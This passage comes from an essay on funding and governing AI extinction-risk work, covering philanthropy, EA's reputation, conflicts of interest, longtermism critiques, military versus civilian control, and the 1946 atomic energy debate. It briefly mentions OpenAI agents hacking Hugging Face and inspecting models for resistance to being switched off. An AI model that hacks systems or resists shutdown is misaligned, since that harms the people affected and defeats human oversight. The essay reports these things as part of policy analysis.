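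0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The foundation practises what it calls "hits-based giving", tolerating many grants that achieve nothing because it expects a few big successes to make up for them. Grants that might do harm are much harder to justify, and Muehlhauser thought many AI policy grants carried that risk. Stricter rules in America and Europe, for example, might reduce the danger, or they might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. The foundation therefore favoured research, training and advice over campaigns for particular laws.

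### A democracy's risk capital

Donors can use the neglectedness test to decide where to give, but it does not explain why a democracy should want rich people to make such choices. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, tried to explain this in *Just Giving* (2018). He is critical of large foundations, which he sees as private power over public life, subsidised through the tax system. He defends them only if they do something that governments and markets do badly, which he calls "discovery".

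Nobody knows in advance which policies will work, so a democracy has to experiment. Politicians avoid experiments that might fail before the next election, and companies avoid those that won't make money. A foundation doesn't answer to voters or customers, so it can back a risky idea and wait decades for the result. Reich calls foundations a democracy's "risk capital" and wants them to do "what democratic governments routinely fail to do: think long", as quoted in Ashoka University's review of *Just Giving*. On this view, foundations are useful because they are unaccountable, though that usually counts against them in a democracy.

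That freedom comes with conditions. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Philanthropy as Democracy Enhancement*, which Reich wrote with three colleagues, advises donors to learn the field, consult experts and the people affected, commit for many years, publish their failures and plan from the start for someone else to take over. Andrew Carnegie, for example, paid for early public libraries that local governments came to run. Reich and his colleagues say a privately funded programme "auditions" for public support, and the public can reject it.

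AI risk met most of these conditions in 2016. The danger seemed distant, and companies had little commercial reason to pay for safety research. Before committing, the foundation asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics. By the time Karnofsky wrote, 25 had agreed. The foundation also published its doubts, including a fear that it was in an "echo chamber" with its advisers and the EA community.

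Reich defends foundations because they can wait, but that condition fits less well now. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and gave this as a reason to spend faster. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the one who investigated it. This speed may be sensible if time is short, but a foundation in a hurry needs a different defence, such as being able to act faster than a government.

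It is also hard to show that an experiment on extinction risk has worked. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction could happen only once, so nobody can learn from past cases. If it does not happen, nobody can tell which grants helped. Donors have to rely on indirect signs, and people with different theories of the danger interpret them differently. A government can check whether a test measures hacking skill, but not whether the test made human extinction less likely.

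In July 2026, Reich and Berger debated these questions in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, published in Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from Coefficient Giving. Reich said that donors should approach government as humble petitioners. He also thought some EA giving had strayed too far from evidence, and that bets about events 300 years away were mostly "guesswork". That criticism applies to some arguments for preventing extinction, especially those that count the lives of distant generations. It is weaker against someone who expects superintelligence within ten years.

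Berger thought that Reich asked too much of donors. He saw a large gift, much like a small one, as someone's attempt to act on their own idea of a good world. He also argued that philanthropy has a role beyond experiment, because governments neglect people who cannot vote for them. The people who would benefit most from a malaria vaccine, for example, have no vote in American elections. The same is true of most people an American superintelligence might kill. Reich replied that lasting solutions still need the state, and that humanitarian charity is a worthy second best where the state has failed.

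### What the grants bought

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the American government (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services, and his founding team included former CIA and Pentagon staff, so a charity was paying people with security backgrounds to advise security institutions.

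The foundation wanted national security officials to get such advice because it doubted their judgment. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that they often care too much about technological superiority. A country ahead of its rivals can still suffer a terrible accident, and trying hard to stay ahead could make accidents and arms races more likely. The foundation tried to give these officials better advice, and did not conclude that donors should keep AI away from them.

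Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the foundation's total to about $102 million. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Former employees worked for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and government reports cited the centre's research. CSET reported these results itself, and they are evidence of influence rather than of lower risk. Another CSET article quotes Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny, as saying the first grant had been "basically a risk". CSET has passed only part of Reich's audition, because the government used its people and research but did not take over its funding.

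The foundation also supported RAND. A 2020 grant funded Andrew Lohn's research on how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. Later support went to research on protecting model weights from theft and on building limits into AI chips. Both bear on the espionage that worries supporters of military control. Coefficient Giving counts this work among its successes but gives no amounts and names no resulting policy, so there is little to judge it by.

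Tests of dangerous abilities are a better example of what Reich has in mind. Besides the hacking test Cybench, the foundation supported LAB-Bench, which measures skill at biological research. A private donor paid for these tools, and public safety institutes then adopted them. Even if the institutes would eventually have made their own, the funding let them start sooner, which could be valuable when new models appear every few months.

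Training programmes helped prepare people whom governments could later hire. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact's online courses have trained over 4,500 people, including some who now work at the United Nations and the UK AI Security Institute. Other graduates of these programmes went to AI companies, and people in the field disagree about whether that makes the world safer.

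### Grants that may have backfired

The foundation's most disputed AI grant was $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Critics say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly later, and that the grant gave the foundation some say over safety there. Campos and Schiff describe both positions without taking a side.

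If OpenAI did not need the money, as this defence holds, the grant's value depends almost entirely on the influence that came with it. Nobody can test how OpenAI would have behaved without the foundation, so the dispute may never be settled. Still, a gift meant to reduce extinction risk could have increased it. By Muehlhauser's arithmetic, even a modest chance of that should have counted heavily against the grant.

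Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs facilities and programmes for people who work on AI risk, shut down one of its core programmes. It was seriously worried that the programme might have done more harm than good by giving people opportunities to speed up AI progress. Unlike environmental groups, which can measure wildlife or carbon emissions, Lightcone had no equivalent way to see whether it was helping.

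The foundation has also admitted that it was slow to see how better AI models made technical safety research more valuable, and in 2025 it said it was "playing catch-up". A smaller donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting some of that research in the meantime. When one foundation supplies most of a field's money, an error by a few of its staff can hold back the whole field.

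### Is AI risk still neglected?

Coefficient Giving responded to its dominance in AI safety funding by asking for more donors. In October 2025 it said it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. This estimate comes from the funder's own appeal for donations, which gives reasons but no calculation.

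Some of the reasons for donors besides Good Ventures to give are persuasive. Good Ventures turns down certain good projects, including some by conservative policy groups, so other donors can fund them. A group that lobbies in Europe is more credible if it has European donors, as is a right-leaning group if it has right-leaning ones. Many grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so another donor's dollar can allow Good Ventures to add about a dollar.

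The matching dollar adds less than it seems to, because Good Ventures might otherwise have spent it on a different AI safety grant. The estimate compares one private donor's gifts with another's, not donors with governments, and it was made before the foundation's giving roughly tripled in 2026.

That growth also weakens the original case for giving, since a cause with more than $1 billion a year is less neglected than one with a few million. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment appeal on the EA Forum, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that the main shortage is of people who can find and vet projects. Coefficient Giving likewise says that staff time is its main constraint. By the neglectedness test, a skilled person who joins the field may now add more than another donation does. Donors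 can reply that the sums are still tiny relative to the danger, though that argument rests on importance rather than neglectedness and supports government spending at least as well.

### Who checks the state and the companies?

Another argument for charitable funding is that it can pay for researchers who gain nothing if an AI model passes its tests. This argument would hold even if governments spent generously. If the Pentagon took over the leading AI labs, it would build the most powerful system, test it and decide whether the results were good enough, and secrecy rules could prevent anyone outside from checking. A private company that tests its own products has a similar conflict of interest.

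Epoch AI, which the foundation supports, publishes data on computing power and model trends that companies have little commercial reason to release, and the British government has cited its work. Redwood's part in investigating the Hugging Face hack is another example, because outsiders would have had less reason to believe OpenAI's account if it had investigated alone.

The foundation has also paid for work that disagrees with it. One group it funded found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while RAND, which it also funded, found that existing models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The two studies looked at somewhat different conditions, so both may be right. The foundation ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged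 the foundation's views. A military agency could fund its critics too, but would find that harder if their conclusions threatened one of its current projects.

Independent researchers would still have to ask for access to an unreleased model, and a classified project might refuse. A regulator with a right of entry would be more useful than a rich foundation for inspecting such models.

Charitable funding may also become less independent of AI companies. In the Asterisk debate, Berger estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected to Anthropic could together have about $400 billion for philanthropy at current valuations. Having several donors protects a group from any one of them, but it helps much less if most of them own shares in the companies the group is supposed to check.

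## Why charitable funding looks odd to outsiders

Few Americans have heard of effective altruism (EA), the movement that pays for much of the work on AI extinction risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to EA, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Twelve percent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. After asking people to explain effective altruism in their own words, the researchers estimated that only 1 to 2 percent of adults knew what it was. A 2023 YouGov poll had put the figure at 22 percent, which *Are 1-in-5 Americans familiar with EA?* (Moss, 2023) called "exceptionally unlikely to be true".

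Of those who knew about EA, 65 to 70 percent felt positive about it and 20 to 28 percent felt negative. These figures are rough because they come from about a hundred people at most. In the first round of the survey, *Pulse 2024*, only 51 percent of those with the clearest knowledge felt positive and 38 percent felt negative. People who had heard of FTX gave EA lower ratings. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried ran until it collapsed, and he is now serving 25 years for fraud.

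Rethink Priorities also showed a short description of EA to the people who had not heard of it. Fifty-seven percent liked the idea and 7 percent disliked it. The description mentioned AI last, after global poverty and factory farming. Rethink Priorities did not ask respondents whether a charity or an army should pay for protection against extinction. The survey also came before the Trump White House began attacking EA, which Olson (2026) describes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. So the claim that many outsiders find the funding odd rests mostly on commentary from journalists, academics and political opponents. They raise several objections, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

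### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruism became known for asking people to buy mosquito nets for families in poor countries. To someone who gave for that reason, a grant to AI researchers in California looks like a different kind of activity. In a dissertation on the movement, Mollie Gleiberman writes that donations to a malaria charity go to some of the poorest people in the world, whereas much of the money for AI risk goes to effective altruists themselves, including students at elite universities.

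In the Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt draws on Gleiberman's work and accuses EA's founders of planning from the start to attract people with global poverty and then move them on to AI. Her evidence comes mostly from old posts on the movement's forums. In 2011 one organiser advised a careers group to talk about "lives saved" in public and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk". (X-risk, or existential risk, means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.) Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that people could immediately see the good only in "sending money to Africa", so AI could not be the public face of EA. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed the same year that their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

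Some members disliked this too. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was glad to find that the movement's core cared most about the far future, but uneasy that its public material gave a different impression. He compared the arrangement, with some exaggeration, to "a conspiracy or a church".

These posts are good evidence that several influential people wanted to play down AI in public, but weaker evidence of a plan to deceive, because different people wrote them over several years on forums that anyone could read. Some of the posts also describe people changing their minds. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, wrote in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and then found the arguments about existential risk convincing. One would expect this in a movement that tells its members to compare causes and follow the argument. By 2019 an EA guide was warning organisers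 to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody felt misled.

Funding for AI work did not replace funding for malaria nets. The Associated Press reported that in July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health and poverty charities, to $1 billion. A donor who gave to a malaria charity in 2012 paid for malaria work. The people with the best grounds for complaint are recruits who joined to fight poverty and found that their careers advisers wanted them to work on AI.

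The two causes came together partly because the same people cared about both. The philosopher Alice Crary traces the connection in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026). Toby Ord, who named EA with MacAskill, was already working with Nick Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. On Crary's account, the worry about AI came before the movement and helped to shape it. She means this as a criticism, but it also undermines the idea that EA began as a poverty charity and later changed its purpose.

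Rich donors have traditionally paid for universities and the arts as well as helping the poor, as Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) points out. A grant to a university AI lab is not so different. The article's complaint is about loyalty, and its subtitle describes EA as a movement that "asks americans to care less about america". In Compact, William Thibeau, director of the American Military Project at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly objects to the belief that a stranger on another continent has the same moral claim on a person as that person's own daughter.

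Outsiders may be surprised to see charities do defence work partly because a soldier swears to protect one country, while an effective altruist tries to count everyone equally. Extinction would kill everyone in the soldier's country too, so the two should agree on preventing it. They could still disagree about how, for example if slowing down American AI companies made the world safer but gave China a chance to catch up.

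### If the threat were real, the armed forces would be on it

Governments spend enormous sums on spotting threats. If AI might kill everyone, an outsider would expect military and intelligence agencies to have noticed and taken over work on the risk from charities long ago. Since charities still fund this work, the outsider may conclude that these agencies looked into the danger and did not believe in it.

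It is hard to find anyone who sets this argument out in print, but it is a reasonable one, and Bayes' rule can show how much it proves. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of new evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent chance that the threat is real. They think security agencies would have acted by now with probability 0.6 if it is real, and with probability 0.1 if it is not, since agencies sometimes respond to false alarms. All of these numbers are illustrative. Inaction then has a probability of 0.4 if the threat is real and 0.9 if it is not, so after seeing the agencies do nothing, the person should believe in the threat with probability

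(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10 percent.

The agencies' silence has cut the estimate in half. But now suppose that agencies often miss new kinds of threat, and would have acted with a probability of only 0.2 even if this one were real. The answer becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.88 ≈ 18 percent.

The argument from security agencies' silence depends on how good they are at noticing a danger that has never happened before. If they are bad at it, their silence is almost no evidence about the risk.

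Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who teaches a class on the end of the world at Tufts University's Fletcher School, gives three reasons to think governments are not very good at preventing disasters. People respond more readily to urgent crises than to slowly emerging threats. Very few organisations exist mainly to prevent disasters rather than prepare for them. And voters reward politicians for responding to a crisis but hardly ever for preventing one, because they rarely think about what would otherwise have happened. The slow American responses to Covid and to the atomic bomb, which Aschenbrenner used to predict a government project, fit this pattern.

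AI extinction risk is also an awkward fit for an army. Armed forces prepare for enemies, and a company that loses control of its own software is not an enemy. Unless a president or legislature assigns the problem to a particular agency, officials in each one can reasonably assume that another is responsible. But defence ministries do plan for remote dangers, including wars they think unlikely. They might have noticed this risk if it were serious, so their inaction is some evidence that it isn't.

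Security agencies' silence was stronger evidence against the threat in 2016 than it is now, because agencies have since begun to act. Anyone who counted their silence as evidence against the threat has to count their activity as evidence for it. Seeing an agency act would raise the estimate from 20 percent to 60 percent with the first set of numbers, and to 33 percent with the second. This inference holds only if the agency is acting because of the extinction threat, and not for another reason such as buying AI models to win wars.

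### A few donors set the agenda

Drezner thinks the neglect of distant dangers also explains why donors have so much influence. Few interest groups form around a problem that seems decades away, so anyone willing to spend money on it can have an outsized effect on public debate and policy. The remaining funders are, in his words, "really wealthy dudes who read a lot of bad science fiction". He adds that plutocrats are free to think about the far future because a bad year does them little harm.

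Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places such fellows, received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

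A later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that AI and biosecurity staff funded by Open Philanthropy were working in all three of the Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had chosen to look into AI. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided". He said that many people in technology disagreed with EA about AI but had no funding or organisations to make their case.

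Several of the critics Politico interviewed withheld their names because they feared losing grants from EA-linked funders. One of them complained that Washington had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, claimed that managers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win more of the foundation's money. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated the first grant, and that the foundation had never paid it to work on existential risks.

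The Chronicle of Philanthropy profiled Horizon and named the foundation as its funder, so the foundation's influence was not very secret, although Lazzaro (2023) called it covert in Fortune. According to the Chronicle, Horizon justifies its fellowships by saying that policymakers keep struggling to understand new technology. Its fellows have gone to the Defense Department and Congress, so in a small way the charities have been supplying the armed forces with AI expertise.

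Alexander Berger told Politico that people had once derided the foundation's work on pandemics as speculative, and that after Covid "we wished we had done more sooner". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks donors should wait until a danger is obvious, but it barely addresses Hanson's question of why only one side could afford to take part.

The money seems to have bought attention more than agreement. A campaigner cornered Representative Ted Lieu at a screening of a film about AI and nuclear war, but Lieu told Politico he was not sure that AI posed threats on that scale. He wondered why the same groups never pressed him to regulate facial recognition. Senator Cory Booker was more worried about AI already screening job applicants. Three years later, the White House was openly hostile to effective altruism.

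Still, this complaint is better supported than the bait-and-switch charge. Journalists documented who paid whom, and the foundation itself has said it holds too large a share of the field's funding. Thibeau raises the same concern from the right. He says six EA-aligned grantmakers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, a figure that presumably includes causes other than AI, since Manifund's total for AI safety that year was about $570 million. He wants Congress to treat the network like any other concentration of unaccountable power and make it disclose its grants.

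Drezner proposes that other foundations pay for better thinking about existential risk, so that scholars do not have to depend on a few technology billionaires. Congress could also hire more technical staff. Handing the subject to the Pentagon would not solve the problem, because if one military agency paid for most of the research, researchers would be as reluctant to criticise it as Politico's anonymous sources were to criticise Open Philanthropy.

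### When the money comes from AI

Until recently, the largest donor's fortune came mainly from Facebook. Now the biggest new fortunes belong to people who build AI. In August 2026, Pirate Wires predicted "well over $100 billion" for philanthropy once OpenAI and Anthropic went public. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its founders' pledges alone now exceed that prediction.

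| Source of money | Value, $ billion | What to know about the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 112 | Their pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity, at the price when the company listed |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 75 | 5 percent of the company at $1.5 trillion; announced subject to stockholder approval |
| OpenAI Foundation | 167 | Its holdings at the end of 2025, of which $26.8 billion is rights to more shares |
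| Anthropic's employees | no reliable total | Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |

The first figure comes from the Associated Press and the third from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The three add up to $354 billion, not far from the $400 billion that Berger estimated in July. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, roughly estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, twenty times everything in Manifund's table for 2026.

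Almost all of this wealth is in shares, whose price could fall a long way before anyone sells them. Pledges can also lapse, and foundations are often slow to spend. The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held.

Much of the money will go to causes unrelated to extinction. The OpenAI Foundation lists life sciences among its first priorities, alongside AI resilience. In October 2026 it gave $50 million to 163 American community groups, including arts organisations and local news outlets (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's fund might, for example, help workers who lose out to AI. The company plans to keep most of its safety research in-house, because that work also has commercial value.

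The oddest part for outsiders is that people who get rich building a dangerous technology would also fund the groups that warn about it and check it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how close the two sides are. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led work on its latest safety policy, which recommends that independent bodies review the company's safety claims and says these reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews.

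A group that hopes for a second grant may soften a report without being asked. Donors with a stake in an AI company may also prefer groups that make it look responsible to groups that want to shut it down. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. She has her own interest in the funding, and a funder might turn her organisation down for other reasons. But Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving with Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic, so it's unsurprising that people suspect a conflict of interest. In 2025 the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally.

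Dario Amodei has given a different reason for the founders' pledge. He wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported, that he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Giving most of a fortune away is one response to that, and it is better than keeping the money. However, a donor who gives away $100 billion also decides where it goes, so the gift reduces the donor's wealth faster than the donor's power. If a government instead taxed AI companies and spent the money on inspectors, the companies would not choose the inspectors.

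The conflict of interest matters little when a grant buys malaria nets, but it matters a great deal when the grant pays for a test of whether Anthropic's newest model is safe to release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from employees of leading labs when Transformer checked in March 2026. As AI fortunes supply more of the field's money, METR's rule will become more important, and following it will mean turning down more funding.

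### Is extinction the wrong problem?

Some critics would object to the spending whoever paid for it, because they think concern about extinction has distracted people from harm that AI is already doing. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, takes this position in Müller and Spielkamp's paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp object to how effective altruists and longtermists reason about long-term dangers, though they do not dismiss the dangers themselves. Longtermists hold that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions.

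Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp first criticize the assumption that superintelligence is coming. They argue that people who treat it as inevitable ask how to align it with human values but stop asking whether anyone should build it, or who should decide. They also criticize the reasoning that if the future could contain an almost unlimited number of people, even a tiny chance of saving it outweighs everything that happens today. Thibeau, in Compact, cites a longtermist figure of 10⁵⁸ possible future beings, human and digital. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would then be worth 10⁴⁶ lives, a value no hospital or civil rights law could match.

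They also point out that the probabilities in these sums can't be based on observed frequencies, because there are no past cases of a civilisation building superintelligence. Researchers instead ask AI experts for their opinions and put the answers into a formula, which makes a guess look like a measurement. The method also favours dangers that are easy to model. Violations of human rights might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against some later catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp think this route to disaster is about as plausible as misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention.

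This is a good argument against multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous futures, but the case for preventing extinction does not depend on those futures. About 8 billion people are alive now, so a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The 1 percent is a guess, but governments also have to guess the odds of other events that have never happened, such as a full nuclear war, and few people take this as a reason to ignore them.

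Crary makes the harsher charge that the alliance between longtermists and AI companies is reputation laundering on an unprecedented scale. If building safe superintelligence is the most important thing anyone can do for humanity, a company that builds it can present itself as a kind of charity, and its energy use, treatment of workers and biased products look minor by comparison. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient worry for a business, because either the AI stays under control and the profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter.

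The charge fits some of what the companies do, but fits badly with what many people worried about extinction have asked for. According to Politico, EA-linked groups in Washington wanted licences for AI companies, reporting rules and in some cases a complete pause on the largest experiments. A pause would hurt a company's investors a great deal. Licensing is more ambiguous, because small rivals might find it harder to comply than OpenAI would, and several of Politico's sources suspected that this was intended. Pirate Wires reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their own companies down. People who only wanted to improve their employer's reputation would be unlikely to do that.

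Crary also doubts that the danger is coming at all. In her April 2026 talk, she said it was unclear why language models would ever become agents, because real agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. That may be a good definition for moral philosophy, but it does not help much with safety, because a system can do harm whether or not it can reflect on its impulses. Three months after the talk, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

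The two camps compete for money and for politicians' time, as Lieu's complaint about facial recognition suggests. Samuel Hammond, an economist and ally of the EA movement, told Politico that Washington could work on both kinds of problem at once, though he weakened his argument by dismissing much of the concern about biased face recognition as cherry-picked. Some measures would address both kinds. For example, a regulator that can inspect a company's models could look for racial bias and for signs that a model resists being switched off.

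None of these critics wants the armed forces to take over, and they would object to a secret military project even more than they object to foundations. Müller and Spielkamp want parliaments, workplaces and affected communities to decide how AI develops, within limits set by human rights. Crary wants to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education, and to protect the universities where people study power critically.

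## The case for civilian public authority

A government can make a company stop training a model without using soldiers. Tax inspectors, food regulators and courts compel companies every day, unarmed and mostly in public. People who favour civilian authority want to govern AI the same way, with regulators, legislatures, courts and safety institutes in charge. They would turn to the armed forces and intelligence agencies only for help nobody else can give.

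### Is military control inevitable?

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), Anton Leicht argued that neither a government AGI project nor intervention in AI by the great powers' security agencies was certain. Leopold Aschenbrenner had thought the project was inevitable, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a week before Leicht's piece, had assumed the agencies would soon intervene. Leicht uses "securitisation" differently from Barry Buzan and his co-authors. He says AI becomes more securitised whenever AI systems, or decisions about building and using them, move from civilian and commercial hands to the national security sector.

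He saw little sign of such a move in early 2025. AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. China's leaders seemed to treat their AI labs more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

Leicht thought there were good commercial reasons for this. The atomic bomb might never have been built without government money, but AI companies sell something people want, compete hard with one another and raise enormous sums from investors, who might leave if the state took over. He also doubted that current models were much use to an army, because military operations demand far more reliability than office work. The politics looked unfavourable too, because the technology investors in Trump's coalition disliked both the expense of a takeover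 and its interference with business.

Leicht suspected that some of the people predicting securitisation were helping to bring it about. The leading AI companies could use secure, exclusive dealings with the government to keep out start-ups. Firms that sell AI to the military would win contracts. Safety advocates might find that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product were willing to regulate a strategic one. Others then adapt their proposals to the supposed trend, which strengthens it. Leicht joked about the rush to rename the safety institute, not long after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

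A prediction can be true even if people gain from it, and Leicht admitted that he might be wrong. Events in 2026 made several of his observations out of date. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that current models had military value and that officials were more willing to intervene heavy-handedly than he had thought. The June executive order on early access to new models was a small step in the same direction. But the commercial barriers mostly remain, and private investors still own the leading American labs and fund their growth.

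### Leicht's five objections

Leicht thinks people should be slow to accept securitisation, even if it is possible. He worries most about public oversight. Officials could dismiss an outside expert for not having seen the secret systems. They could also remove a choice between risks and benefits from public debate by declaring it a matter of national security. This matters particularly for extinction risk, since people outside government did most of the early work on it.

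His second objection is that securitisation is hard to undo. Once officials have classified the research, companies depend on defence contracts and the Pentagon has a budget for AI, few powerful people have a reason to reverse any of this.

Leicht also expects more international conflict. If a few militaries keep the best AI to themselves, other countries may fear falling permanently behind and fight while they still can. He admits that this might happen even if the AI stayed in civilian hands, in which case the objection fails.

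His fourth concern is that the American AI industry would lose competition and investment. This is more likely to persuade a president than someone who fears extinction and would be glad to see the industry slow down.

Finally, Leicht thinks securitisation would create new safety risks by turning a commercial race into a military one, in which developers rush and cut corners. That depends on how governments behave under military competition, and Leicht offers little evidence on this.

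None of this shows that a regulator would do better. Leicht wanted AI to stay "commercial-first" for a while longer, with the risks handled under ordinary technology law. But someone who thinks AI companies could kill everyone will want a public body with real power over them. The closest precedent is American and began as an argument over whether the Army should keep control of atomic energy.

### The fight over atomic energy

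The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and its leaders expected to shape what came next. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that military lawyers drafted a bill in the last weeks of the war, with help from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led much of America's wartime science. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945, with President Truman's support.

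The May-Johnson bill also formally put atomic energy under a commission with civilian members. But the commissioners would have worked part-time, leaving daily power to an administrator and a deputy, both of whom could have been serving officers. An early draft had reserved four of the nine commission seats for the military. The commission would have controlled raw materials, plants, patents and technical information. Accounts differ on the penalties for breaking its security rules, but Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives them as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

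May allowed one day of hearings, and most of the witnesses were close to the War Department, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the physicists Edward Condon and Leo Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Many scientists had tolerated military control during the war but now wanted to publish and talk to foreign colleagues again. They also feared that the world would see an Army-run programme as a sign that America saw atomic energy only as a weapon.

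Eighty years before Leicht, scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge raised a similar worry about oversight in a petition to the committee. They warned that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review" because its own security rules could hide what it did. But the physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence thought the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings.

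Opponents of the Army's bill formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office in Washington and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation supported their campaign. According to the American Physical Society, May agreed to a second day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. The scientists' group, which helped to stop the bill, was small and private, rather like the groups that donors now fund to work on AI policy.

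In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill with full-time civilian commissioners and much more freedom for research. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, Truman (1946) wrote that the commission should consist only of civilians, though former officers could serve. He also wanted the government to own and produce all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. He thought the "disadvantages of Government monopoly are small" compared with the danger of letting anyone else have the material. According to Atomic Archive, Groves disliked the bill because he thought its security was weak, objected to civilian custody of the bombs, and expected more eminent people to serve as commissioners if the job were part-time.

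In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada through a leak from Groves. Wellerstein writes that Groves was not very worried about the spies, because he had kept Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the news badly hurt the campaign against secrecy. In April, the senators working on McMahon's bill added a committee of military officers and a severe secrecy clause. The House later added FBI checks and raised the maximum penalty for atomic espionage to death. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had gone to Washington for a local scientists' group, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill* that "The bill is terrible but not as bad as it might have been." Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

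### How civilian was the commission?

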